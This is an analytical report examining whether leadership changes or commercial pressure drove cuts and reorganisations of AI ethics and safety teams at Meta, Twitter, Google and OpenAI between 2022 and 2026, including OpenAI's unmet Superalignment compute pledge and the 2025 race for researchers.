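Jerome Pesenti, who ran Meta's AI organisation, left in June 2022. Meta (2022) announced his exit together with a plan to break up the organisation and move most of its teams to the product groups. Pesenti had drawn up the plan because he thought a central organisation could not work closely enough with the products. The Responsible AI team moved to a division called Social Impact. Although the announcement combined a leadership change with a move of safety staff, a successor's beliefs cannot explain the move, because Pesenti designed it.

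In September Meta closed Responsible Innovation, a separate group of about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, had founded it in 2018 to look for ways new products might harm society. By Taylor's account, Meta told the Wall Street Journal that it remained committed to the group's aims and would reassign most of its members, but did not guarantee all of them a job. Most would continue similar work in "more issue-specific teams", according to Android Central's *Meta is disbanding the team responsible for making its products more ethical*.

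Taylor presents the closure as part of Meta's cost-cutting, and the timing fits. But even at half a million dollars each, two dozen people cost only about $12 million a year. In the quarter of the closure, Meta spent $9.2 billion on research and development, 45% more than a year before, and in October it told investors that AI capacity accounted for substantially all of the growth it planned in capital spending for 2023. The slowdown probably explains why managers were looking for teams to close that summer, but explaining why they picked this one requires looking at their priorities.

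Those priorities may not have been new. Zuckerberg had run the company since its founding, controlled a majority of the shareholder votes, and had called doomsday warnings about AI irresponsible as early as 2017. His opinions were much the same in 2018, when Meta set the team up, and in 2022, when Meta closed it. But by then it had become more expensive to keep a team that he may never have valued much. Meta shows how a leader's beliefs could matter only under pressure, and illustrates this better than any lab that changed its chief executive.

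On 27 February 2023 Meta combined its generative AI work into one product group under Ahmad Al-Dahle, a former Apple manager. Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) reported that Meta had been more cautious than Microsoft and Google about adding such models to products, and that researchers on longer-term projects would stay outside the group. Eight months after dispersing its AI teams because centralized ones were too far from the products, Meta was bringing the teams for one technology back together. A Reuters report in The Sun Daily called AI a bright spot for investment in an industry that was cutting thousands of jobs, a description that fit Meta that winter.

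Meta's Responsible AI team lasted until November 2023. It started with 30 people in 2020, grew to nearly 40 and was down to about 25 by the autumn of 2023, according to Insider figures that Benzinga repeated. Meta (2023) reported 66,185 employees across the company at the end of September, 24% fewer than a year before. If the team had peaked in September 2022 and shrunk at the same rate as the company, it would have had about 30 people left. Insider's figure is about five lower, a gap that a few resignations would explain.

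Meta then moved the rest of its Responsible AI team, most of them to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure. *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023), a Reuters report in the Financial Express, quotes the company as saying this would bring the staff closer to the development of its core products. Pesenti had given almost the same reason in June 2022 for breaking up the AI organisation, five months before ChatGPT's release. That makes it more believable that Meta sincerely thought this was a better way to organise its staff, though the reason also suited a company in a hurry.

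A shortage of money can't explain why Meta broke up its responsible AI team, because its revenue for July to September 2023 was 23% higher than a year before and its free cash flow was $13.6 billion. The remaining explanation is the competition that followed ChatGPT, perhaps combined with damage from the earlier layoffs. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* cites Business Insider's report that a restructuring earlier in 2023 had already left a "shell of a team" with little autonomy. ITPro grants that ethics staff inside product groups could speak up during development, but still concludes that Meta had more or less gutted the team.

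The November breakup barely changed staffing, because the same people stayed at Meta, and the company said they would keep working on preventing harm. Any loss was in their authority over decisions. A separate team can have its own manager to argue with the product managers, whereas people in Al-Dahle's group answer to the man responsible for shipping the products. Meta has never published anything showing how often either arrangement delayed a product.

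Zuckerberg's long tenure also makes it easy to miss leadership changes below him. Pesenti left, and Al-Dahle took over the most urgent part of the AI work. These changes were at the level where Bertrand and Schoar found the larger differences in research spending. Outsiders cannot tell whether Al-Dahle's views on AI risk mattered, because too little is on record about what they were before he took the job.

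### Two kinds of safety team

The teams that Meta and Twitter cut worked on the harms of products already in use, such as unfair treatment of some groups of users, privacy violations and opaque recommendations. Meta's *Responsible AI*, the company's account of its work in 2022, describes giving people more control over what they see and making its models more transparent, with help from its civil rights team. Teams that work on catastrophic risk study whether future systems might escape human control or help someone build a weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had well-known teams of that kind in 2022, but Meta and Twitter did not.

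Conclusions about one kind of team don't necessarily apply to the other. A leader can sincerely worry about extinction and think bias audits are a waste of time, and the reverse is just as common. The commercial reasons for keeping the teams also differ. A biased product can bring a lawsuit or drive away advertisers within months, so some ethics work survives because the law requires it. Benzinga describes this in its account of Meta's Responsible AI team, where an insider told Insider that the team's question had become how to make sure that "we don't break any laws or get sued again". The injury studies similarly found that pressure did less damage where companies paid for the consequences.

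Hardly any law in 2022 or 2023 required research on controlling future AI systems, so by that reasoning a catastrophic-risk team should be easier to cut than an ethics team. But catastrophic-risk teams also attract scarce researchers who can do other valuable work at the lab. That gives the lab a commercial reason to keep them, which a social media company mostly doesn't have for its ethics team. The evidence from Meta and Twitter doesn't show which effect is larger.

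### Twitter and the four tests

Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion in April 2022, tried to withdraw in July, and completed the purchase on 27 October after Twitter sued him. He dismissed the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, the same day. On 4 November he laid off about half of the company's roughly 7,500 employees, saying he had no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. The layoffs included almost all of the machine-learning ethics team, a small group under Rumman Chowdhury that had studied whether Twitter's algorithms treated users unfairly. PBS noted that Meta's layoffs came a week after Twitter's.

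Although Twitter was not a frontier lab, the four tests are worth applying to it because its new owner had unusually clear opinions about AI.

Twitter comes closer than most cases to a leadership exit unrelated to the business. Agrawal lost his job because the company was sold, and the date depended more on a lawsuit than on Twitter's results. But the board accepted the offer partly because it doubted that Twitter could do better alone, so the company's weak position had some influence on his exit.

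*A successor whose beliefs differ.* Musk called AI the greatest existential threat to humanity in 2014 and helped found OpenAI in 2015. Agrawal had no comparable public record. So Musk, who was responsible for the cut, probably worried more about AI than Agrawal did, whereas in the usual story the successor worries less.

Musk's takeover of Twitter coincided with large commercial shocks. The purchase added about $13 billion of debt to the company, with interest of more than $1 billion a year, against revenue of about $5 billion in 2021. The advertising market was already weak. By the day of the layoffs, General Motors, General Mills and Audi had paused advertising on Twitter because they were unsure what Musk would do with its content rules.

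The change in safety staff is clear enough, since the ethics team shrank from a small number of people to nearly none. Nobody published what the team cost or how many people elsewhere in the company did similar work.

The third failure is unusual because Twitter's debt and much of its loss of advertisers came from the purchase itself. If they led to the cut, the leadership change caused it through money rather than through Musk's opinion of AI risk. Controlling for debt would therefore understate the effect of Musk's arrival, but without that control a study could not isolate the effect of his beliefs.

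Some of the cut to the ethics team looks like preference. If Musk had spread the layoffs evenly, the team would have kept about half its members. It lost nearly all of them, so somebody judged its work less useful than the average team's. The team audited a social network's algorithms, and cutting it fits with Musk's complaints about how Twitter policed speech. The cut is therefore weak evidence of what he would have done with a team that worked on extinction risk.

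Zuckerberg and Musk argued about AI risk in public in 2017, when Musk said that Zuckerberg's understanding of it was limited. In 2022, within two months of each other, both men's companies got rid of an ethics team while advertising was weak. At least in these two cases, a leader's stated beliefs about extinction were a poor guide to whether his company would keep its ethics team.

### Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind

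Google had two leading AI research groups when ChatGPT came out. Google Brain had started inside the company, and Jeff Dean oversaw it as head of Google's AI research. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, had kept more independence under its co-founder Demis Hassabis. On 20 April 2023 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged them into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge and Dean as chief scientist. Pichai said a single team backed by Google's computing power would make faster progress.

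By then the slowdown and ChatGPT were both affecting Google, and its managers treated them as one problem. In January, Pichai told staff that Google had hired for a different economy from the one it now faced. In Alphabet's February results statement (Alphabet, 2023), he described AI as reaching "an inflection point" and promised to re-engineer the company's costs. MediaPost quotes Ruth Porat, the finance chief, as saying that the savings would support investment in the areas with the most growth. The slowdown left Google with less money to spare, while ChatGPT made its spending on AI more urgent. Outsiders cannot tell how much each shock contributed to any layoff or merger in those months.

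The merger fails at least three of the four tests. It fails the first because Pichai reassigned Dean as part of a response to competition, so the leadership change was related to the business. That response, together with the January layoffs three months earlier, means it also fails the third. It fails the last because Google published no counts of safety researchers at Brain or DeepMind before the merger.

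The merger of Brain and DeepMind is a better case for studying the effect of a leader's beliefs. Hassabis signed the statement on extinction risk the month after the merger, and DeepMind had employed researchers on the safety of advanced AI for years. Dean had said much less about catastrophe in public. The merger therefore probably gave people from Brain a leader who worried more about the long term, while competition was pushing Google to release products faster. If safety's share of the combined lab had risen despite that pressure, it would have been decent evidence that a leader's beliefs can outweigh it.

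Nobody seems to have compared former DeepMind staff with former Brain staff inside Google. Former DeepMind staff had the same leader before and after April 2023, and former Brain staff got a new one, while ChatGPT affected both groups. Subtracting the change among DeepMind's teams from the change among Brain's would remove much of the effect of competition. This would have required a count of each group's safety staff and computing power just before the merger, and a way to follow the two groups afterwards, even though the merger was meant to mix them. Google could still reconstruct some of this from personnel records.

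### The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic sold no advertising in these years, so the slump in ad prices did not affect them, but the launch of ChatGPT did. Comparing them with Meta, Google and Twitter therefore allows a rough difference-in-differences test. If the slump drove the cuts, ethics and safety teams should have shrunk at Meta, Google and Twitter between mid-2022 and mid-2023 and held steady at OpenAI and Anthropic. If the race after ChatGPT drove them, all five companies should have cut these teams, but not before December 2022.

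The broad pattern fits the slump better than the race that followed ChatGPT. Meta and Twitter cut ethics teams before ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, in the middle of the race. Competition alone evidently didn't force a lab to neglect safety, at least in the race's first months. Meta's breakup of its Responsible AI team in November 2023 fits the race better, since Meta had plenty of money by then.

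The comparison doesn't support much more than that, because it can't isolate the cause of the staffing changes. The companies faced different shocks, since ChatGPT threatened Google but benefited OpenAI, which soon received a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft. They also changed different kinds of teams. Meta and Twitter cut ethics staff, while OpenAI added people to work on systems smarter than humans.

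Anthropic also had a financial shock. The founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had led Anthropic's large 2022 funding round, and FTX went bankrupt that November, nineteen days before ChatGPT came out. Google then invested in Anthropic, so a company in the affected group was helping to pay for the safety work of a company in the comparison group. No choice of dates can remove this spillover.

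Microsoft fits neither group. Advertising is a small part of its business, yet it laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, soon after announcing 10,000 job cuts as customers slowed their spending on software. The slump in advertising was part of a wider retreat by technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic. The start-ups escaped that as well, mainly because they had been too small to over-hire.

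## OpenAI from November 2023 to the end of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Ten months later it dissolved the team that led this research. Sam Altman was chief executive at both times, but in between the board dismissed and then reinstated him, and most of the directors who had voted him out lost their seats. Many people inside and outside the company concluded that the faction worried about safety had lost, and had lost its budget as a result. During the same ten months OpenAI also faced a chip shortage and stronger rivals, and had a large share sale.

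### The order of events

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led jointly by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, on 5 July 2023. Leike said on Twitter that most of the company's earlier alignment team had joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Much of the team therefore already worked at OpenAI, so counting all its members as new safety staff would overstate the growth that summer.

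On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Sutskever, a director as well as chief scientist, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran the company over the weekend, and then the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace her. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) recounts that Sutskever said he regretted his part and voted to reinstate Altman. Altman returned five days after his dismissal.

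Of the four directors who had removed Altman, Adam D'Angelo kept his seat, while Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, described a shift from mostly technical and academic directors to people with backgrounds in technology and business.

| Date | Leaders and safety staff | Business and money |
|---|---|---|
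| July 2023 | OpenAI creates the Superalignment team and pledges 20% of its computing power | Microsoft has invested $10 billion earlier in the year |
| 14 November 2023 | | Altman pauses new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions for lack of capacity |
| 17 to 22 November 2023 | The board dismisses Altman and takes him back | Staff are waiting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion |
| February 2024 | | Staff sell shares at a valuation of at least $80 billion |
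| 13 May 2024 | | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| 14 to 17 May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike leave, and the Superalignment team ends | |
| July 2024 | OpenAI moves the head of its Preparedness team to other work | |
| August 2024 | John Schulman leaves for Anthropic and Brockman goes on leave | |
| 25 September 2024 | Murati and Bob McGrew, the head of research, announce their exits | OpenAI is negotiating a funding round |
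| 2 October 2024 | | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage leaves, and his AGI Readiness team ends | |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, a safety leader, leaves | SoftBank agrees to buy up to $1.5 billion of shares from staff |

OpenAI could raise as much money as it needed throughout this period. The source for the $10 billion figure from Microsoft is The Mendocino Voice (2026), a Californian news site that covered the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Investors valued the company at nearly twice as much in October 2024 as in February. If pressure reduced safety resources, OpenAI was short of chips or managers' attention rather than cash.

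The funding still mattered because investors in the October round could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not free its commercial arm from the nonprofit's control within two years. The share sales also affected headcount directly, since a researcher who has just sold some stock can more easily afford to resign. Some departures after February 2024 might therefore have happened even without a quarrel about safety.

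### What the 20% meant

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the 20% of secured computing power, spread over four years, to the problem of steering and controlling superintelligent AI. It called the new team the "chief basic research bet" and said OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute. Because the promise was to the problem rather than the team, computing power that other teams used on it would presumably have counted towards the 20%.

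In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Fortune journalist Kahn (2024) reports that about six people who knew the team's work all said it never received anything close to 20%. The team got far less in the regular allocation, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Managers also routinely refused its researchers' requests for "flex" computing power, the extra capacity that teams can request between reviews.

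One of these people said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Depending on how the sources are read, the amount OpenAI owed by the time it closed the team varies enormously. The table gives these amounts as percentages of the computing power secured by July 2023. The table's example of a team that received 3% is hypothetical, because nobody has published the real figure.

| Reading | Due in the first year | Would 3% have been enough? |
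|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 20% | No |
| 5% a year, adding up to 20% | 5% | No |
| 1% or 2% a year at first, with the bulk in year four | 1% or 2% | Yes |

Kahn's sources show that OpenAI did not meet its pledge under the first reading. Under the third, it could have been on schedule when it dissolved the team, although dissolving it would make an observer doubt that the fourth year's chips were ever coming. The word "secured" is also difficult to interpret, because labs reserve computing power by contract, often well before the chips are running. Part of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 may not have existed yet.

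This prevents a test of leaders' beliefs, which requires a shortfall with a known starting date. If OpenAI owed 20% from the first year, the shortfall began almost immediately, months before the board crisis, under the leaders who had made the promise. If most of the chips were due in 2027, there was no shortfall to explain. If OpenAI had wanted its promise to be checkable, it would have stated it in chip-hours per quarter.

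### When the shortage began

Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months. Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account and said that access to computing power got worse after the board crisis. The other source disagreed, saying the shortages had affected the team from the beginning and had nothing to do with Sutskever's part in the attempt to remove Altman.

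The beliefs explanation depends on the majority's version, the only one in which access was better before a change of leadership and worse after it. But the explanation doesn't identify anyone whose beliefs had changed. Altman's public position on extinction risk was the same in January 2024 as in July 2023. McGrew refused the team's requests, and Murati and others were involved in the decisions, according to the same sources. McGrew and Murati both held senior posts before and after the crisis.

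A defender of the explanation could reply that Altman had never cared as much as he said, and that the old board had kept him in check. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gave this some support when she told the jury in May 2026 that the new directors had lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, The Mendocino Voice reports. On this account, Altman's beliefs stayed the same and began to show once nobody could overrule him, much as national leaders' deaths have a strong effect on growth in autocracies. But the same things would have happened if Altman had sincerely worried about extinction, given way to commercial pressure and no longer had a board to stop him.

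Chips became scarcer for everyone at about the same time. Altman paused new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions three days before his dismissal because use had outgrown OpenAI's capacity, and they did not reopen until mid-December. A research team asking for spare chips that winter would have struggled to get them even if Sutskever had been at the office. Google announced Gemini in December, and in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which many users preferred to GPT-4. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and made it available to free users.

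If the one dissenting account is right, the crisis can't have caused the shortage, because the leaders who made the promise failed to keep it from the start. Either they had never considered it very important or they had misjudged how many chips they could spare, and neither explanation requires a change of leader.

Both accounts may also be partly true, since access could have been poor in the autumn of 2023 and worse by the spring. Other insiders describe a decline that was already under way. Leike said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Campbell testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products over her years there. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that his worries began before the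 crisis. Comparing the months before and after November 2023 would therefore attribute to the crisis any decline that would have happened anyway.

OpenAI could settle much of this from its own records. If managers refused most teams' flex requests more often after November, the cause was a general shortage. If they refused only Superalignment's, something about that team or its leaders had changed.

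### Beliefs and standing

Kahn's sources attributed this more to standing than to belief. Without Sutskever, they said, the team had no one with enough political capital to win arguments about its computing power. He never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, although he did not formally leave until May. Some journalists reported that he was still leading the team remotely, but the sources denied this and said he had no access to its work.

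As far as anyone knows, Sutskever was as worried about superintelligence in December 2023 as in October, but he had lost his influence. Leike, who stayed, was at least as alarmed, but he had no board seat or founder's authority. The team still had a leader who cared about the problem and, on this account, lost access to chips anyway.

Beliefs still matter. A co-founder with the same standing who thought superintelligence was a fantasy would not have used that standing to support this team. The resources a lab devotes to safety may depend on someone having both the conviction and the authority to secure them, in which case the loss of either would look the same in the budget. Bertrand and Schoar's estimates for individual managers can't separate conviction from authority either.

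There are two reasons to be careful with the sources' explanation. First, Sutskever's standing had not helped the team much. By all six accounts, it never came close to 20%, even during the four months when he was chief scientist, a director and one of its two leaders. Second, Murati does not fit very well into a simple story in which Altman's allies punished Sutskever's researchers. Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 that she had supplied most of the material in the memo he wrote against Altman for the board. Yet by the account of Kahn's sources, she was also among the executives involved in refusing his team's requests. She was responsible for products that needed chips, and may have refused for that reason.

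### Altman and Brockman's answer

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike publicly, thanking him and saying that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. Kahn describes their approach as emphasizing tests of models in development much more than theoretical ways to make future, more powerful models safe. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They did not say how much computing power the Superalignment team had received.

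If they meant it, the change in May was a shift between kinds of safety work, and total safety resources may have fallen less than the end of one team suggests. The usual story also overlooks that two leaders can agree on the probability of catastrophe but disagree about whether research on systems that don't exist yet will help prevent it. A leader who doubts the research might cut it while remaining just as worried about catastrophe.

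The commercial explanation fits just as well. The leaders said they preferred the kind of safety work that the business needed anyway, so their statements aren't evidence for one motive over the other.

The new structure was defensible. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes noted that OpenAI had moved the researchers into its wider research arm rather than keeping them isolated, though he acknowledged that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Meta had said much the same about its Responsible AI staff six months earlier. Most of the people at both companies kept jobs, at least at first, but lost a manager whose task was to argue for their work.

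Later evidence counts somewhat against the promise of more testing. The newsletter Obsolete cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. A spokesperson disputed this and said the company's practices were still very rigorous. Better tools might explain the faster testing, but most readers would not have expected it after the reply to Leike.

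### The departures after May

In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained by August 2024. He said people had left gradually, "sort of individually giving up". Meanwhile, the company grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to roughly 1,700 in September 2024. If all 30 were on staff in November 2023, the group's share of employees fell from about 4% to about 1%, a steeper drop than the fall in its numbers.

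These figures are shaky. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he must have relied on former colleagues for the later count. His figure of 30 also excludes people who worked on the safety of current products, the area Altman and Brockman said they would expand. He acknowledged that some of those who remained had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

John Schulman's departure is one of two that are hard to read as protests. Schulman, a co-founder, took over alignment research after Leike left, then went to Anthropic less than three months later. He said that he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he was confident OpenAI would thrive without him. His statement is consistent with frustration, but also with being tired of management. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Leike had already joined Anthropic. Because Anthropic gained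 some of the people OpenAI lost, it is a poor comparison for OpenAI.

In the post announcing his exit, which Goldman and Kahn quote, Sutskever said he was confident that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial". His co-leader said nearly the opposite the same week. Under oath in 2025, Sutskever gave a different kind of reason for leaving, saying he had a "big new vision" that better suited a new company.

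OpenAI reassigned some safety leaders itself. In July 2024 it moved Aleksander Mądry, who ran the Preparedness team, to work on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". This complaint is again about how much authority safety leaders had, and nobody suggests that Candela cared less about catastrophe than Mądry did.

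Miles Brundage, the company's adviser on readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and OpenAI spread his team across other departments. He cited limits on what he could publish, and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". His criticism covered companies with quite different leaders, which counts against blaming Altman's beliefs in particular.

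Murati and McGrew left a month before Brundage. If their personal doubts about safety had deprived the Superalignment team of resources, conditions for safety staff should have improved after they left, but the AGI Readiness team still closed. This is weak evidence for causes that outlast individual executives, since a month is a short time and Altman remained.

OpenAI also created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. In September Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined the board in August, became its chair. These changes formally made the committee more independent of the chief executive. Outsiders know little about how often it has delayed a release.

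### How far to trust the insiders

Almost everything known about safety resources at OpenAI in this period comes from people who worked there. They saw things that no outsider could, but most of them had something to gain or lose from what they said.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company, or both. OpenAI's exit agreements forbade former employees to criticise the company or acknowledge the clause, and threatened to take back their vested shares if they did. Those who refused to sign would also forfeit shares. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that the company had never enforced it and that it would change its paperwork. Because former staff could praise OpenAI freely but not criticise it, the silence of most of them before May 2024 tells us very little about what they thought.

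Anonymity also makes it hard to tell whether the five sources are independent. Colleagues on a team of about 25 talk to each other, so if one of them attended the budget meetings and told the rest, a reporter would hear the same account five times. The dissenter may have been better or worse placed to know what happened.

Leike had an obvious stake because he ran the team, had lost the arguments over chips, and soon went to a competitor to do similar work. He gave up enough by resigning that he is unlikely to have exaggerated for advantage, but his account is more reliable on the growing difficulty of getting chips than on the reasons for it.

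There is better evidence that Kokotajlo was sincere. He declined to sign the exit agreement, risking shares he valued at about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal shows how strongly he distrusted OpenAI's leaders, but he said he had no access to what happened behind the scenes after the crisis.

In a sworn statement filed in April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Anthropic, said Altman had directly lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Fortune (2025) reports that Markov also inferred that Altman was probably lying about OpenAI's commitment to its charter. The charter claim is the one that matters here, but it is less reliable because Markov was guessing at Altman's beliefs from his character, while the claim about the exit agreements rests on something employees heard Altman say.

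Sutskever's testimony shows that an honest witness can be wrong. His memo for the board accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, but he did not check its main claims with the people involved. He later admitted that he had only thought he knew whether Altman opposed a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo. His information came from Murati. However, his stake in OpenAI is worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). Criticising the chief executive was unlikely to raise the value of that stake, which makes his basic complaint about Altman's candour more credible.

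Memory is also a problem. According to the Mendocino Voice's report of her testimony, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team and the Superalignment team, but OpenAI had closed Superalignment in May. The error may be hers or the reporter's. Either way, a researcher who relied on this account would date the closure after the October fundraising and might well conclude that the fundraising had caused it.

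The trial did not fill the gaps in the record. According to ABC News, the judge told the lawyers at the start that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", so they had little reason to establish how many chips the safety researchers had. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal.

### Altman's five days and Sutskever's six months

Altman's brief removal and Sutskever's loss of his role between November 2023 and May 2024 are the two leadership changes in this period worth checking against the four tests.

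Altman's removal largely meets the first two criteria. The board acted because it did not trust him, and the business was flourishing. McCauley testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also described doubts about the nonprofit's oversight of the company as the stakes for safety were rising, so the cause of his exit was not entirely separate from safety. But it was separate from sales and competition, which is rare at a lab. His successor, Shear, also held different beliefs. Before his appointment, Shear had said publicly that he wanted AI development to slow down and had put the chance of catastrophe between 5% and 50%.

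Shear lasted about three days as chief executive. OpenAI set its computing budget every quarter, so he had no time to change it, and he spent those days dealing with a staff that was threatening to quit. Had he stayed for a year, OpenAI would have provided the best evidence yet on whether a chief executive's beliefs affect safety spending. Altman's return also had commercial causes, including pressure from investors and a pending deal that would have let employees sell their shares. The employees may have been loyal to Altman, worried about their money, or both. Either way, a chief executive who wanted to go slower would have needed the consent of the employees, who could all take jobs at Microsoft.

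Sutskever's case is stronger than Altman's on the cause of the exit. He lost his influence because he had backed the losing side in a dispute about Altman's honesty, and chip supply and sales played no part. But the case fails on the successor, because nobody took over his part in the budget arguments. When Leike also left, OpenAI gave alignment research to Schulman, who cared enough about the subject to move to Anthropic for it. The change therefore removed an advocate with standing without replacing him with anyone known to hold contrary beliefs.

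Both cases fail the third test, since the subscription freeze began three days before the crisis and new rival models followed within weeks. For the fourth test, there are two rough headcounts from former employees or people close to the team, but they cover different groups. There is no figure for computing power, and OpenAI has not released the quarterly allocations from July 2023 to May 2024, which would show whether the team got fewer chips after November and how many fewer.

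## The competition for researchers in 2025 and Meta's new laboratory

OpenAI's safety researchers were short of chips in early 2024. A year later the labs were also competing for experienced researchers, and Meta tried to attract them by paying far more than its rivals. In the same weeks it hired an outsider, Alexandr Wang, to run its AI work. Mark Zuckerberg remained chief executive, so any new beliefs Wang brought entered the company one level below the top.

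### Disputed offers

In June 2025 Sam Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Meta employees that Altman was being dishonest. He said that only a few people in senior roles could get such sums, and that the money came as a package with several parts. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who had just left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, wrote that he had not received a $100 million bonus and called the story fake news. The next day Meta signed four more OpenAI researchers, according to Gurman and Wagner (2025).

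Altman and Bosworth each had a reason to slant their accounts. Altman wanted his staff to admire the colleagues who stayed, and Bosworth was talking to thousands of people who might have asked for the same money.

By the end of July, Fortune (2025) was reporting that Meta had offered hundreds of millions of dollars to researchers at OpenAI, Google, Apple and Anthropic. The largest reported offer to one person was up to $1.5 billion over six years, which the Wall Street Journal said Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Mira Murati's start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch turned Meta down in the summer but joined the company in the autumn.

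Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, became Meta's first chief AI officer and the head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

The competition continued into 2026. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reports that Metz moved from Thinking Machines back to OpenAI and then to Meta within a year. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that Tulloch waited until Meta's Muse assistant was out before leaving the company in September 2026. Meta therefore had no calm period after Wang's arrival to compare with the period before it.

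### What high pay does to a safety share

Pay on this scale can make a safety team that has lost nobody look as if it has collapsed when measured by its share of payroll. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, ten of whom work on safety, and everyone earns $1 million. Safety accounts for 10% of both staff and payroll. If the lab then hires ten model researchers at $20 million each, its payroll rises to $300 million. The safety team still earns $10 million, but its share of payroll falls to about 3%, while its share of staff falls only to about 9%.

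| What the lab does | Safety share of staff | Safety share of payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with 10 safety staff among 100, all on $1 million | 10% | 10% |
| Adds 10 model researchers on $20 million each | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Then doubles the safety team's pay to stop it leaving | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| Or leaves pay alone and hires one safety researcher on $20 million | 9.9% | 9.4% |

The safety team does the same work in the first three rows. In the last row, the lab has hired one person and almost restored the original payroll share, but one researcher, however good, probably isn't enough for a lab adding ten model researchers.

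A lab that pays $20 million for researchers who improve its models and $1 million for researchers who make them safe is more anxious to hire the first group. But the gap is poor evidence of any one leader's beliefs, because pay also depends on what rivals offer. Even a leader who worries a great deal about catastrophe has no reason to pay a safety researcher twenty times what anyone else is offering.

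The pay rises also spread to labs whose leaders had not changed. OpenAI gave large one-off bonuses to some of its researchers and engineers in August 2025, and The Verge reported that the recipients included safety staff. If so, the bonuses raised OpenAI's spending on safety that summer without adding any hours of safety work.

### A setback, a call and a memo

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 to a lukewarm reception, and Zuckerberg then began asking outsiders for advice. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) summarises a podcast in which he and Wang described what followed. Two days after a call of about 44 minutes, Wang sent Zuckerberg a long memo on what he would do in his position. He advised hiring a few exceptional people and being willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was unhappy with Llama 4 and prepared to rebuild the team.

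Meta first tried a smaller change in late May, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). It split its AI staff into a product team and a group for general-purpose models, which Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel led jointly. About five weeks later, Zuckerberg announced the new division in a staff memo. Fortune (2025) described it as an overhaul after months of Meta struggling to keep up, and noted that Meta planned to spend $64 billion to $72 billion on infrastructure that year, up from $28 billion in 2023.

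The commercial setback came before the leadership change and, by Zuckerberg's own account, caused it. The turnover studies found the same pattern at ordinary companies. In the conversation as Witman reports it, the two men discussed recruiting and the quality of the models. Nothing in it suggests that Zuckerberg chose Wang for his opinion of AI risk.

Wang remained under pressure after he arrived. At the end of 2025, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told him several times that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta spent $72.2 billion on infrastructure that year and expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026.

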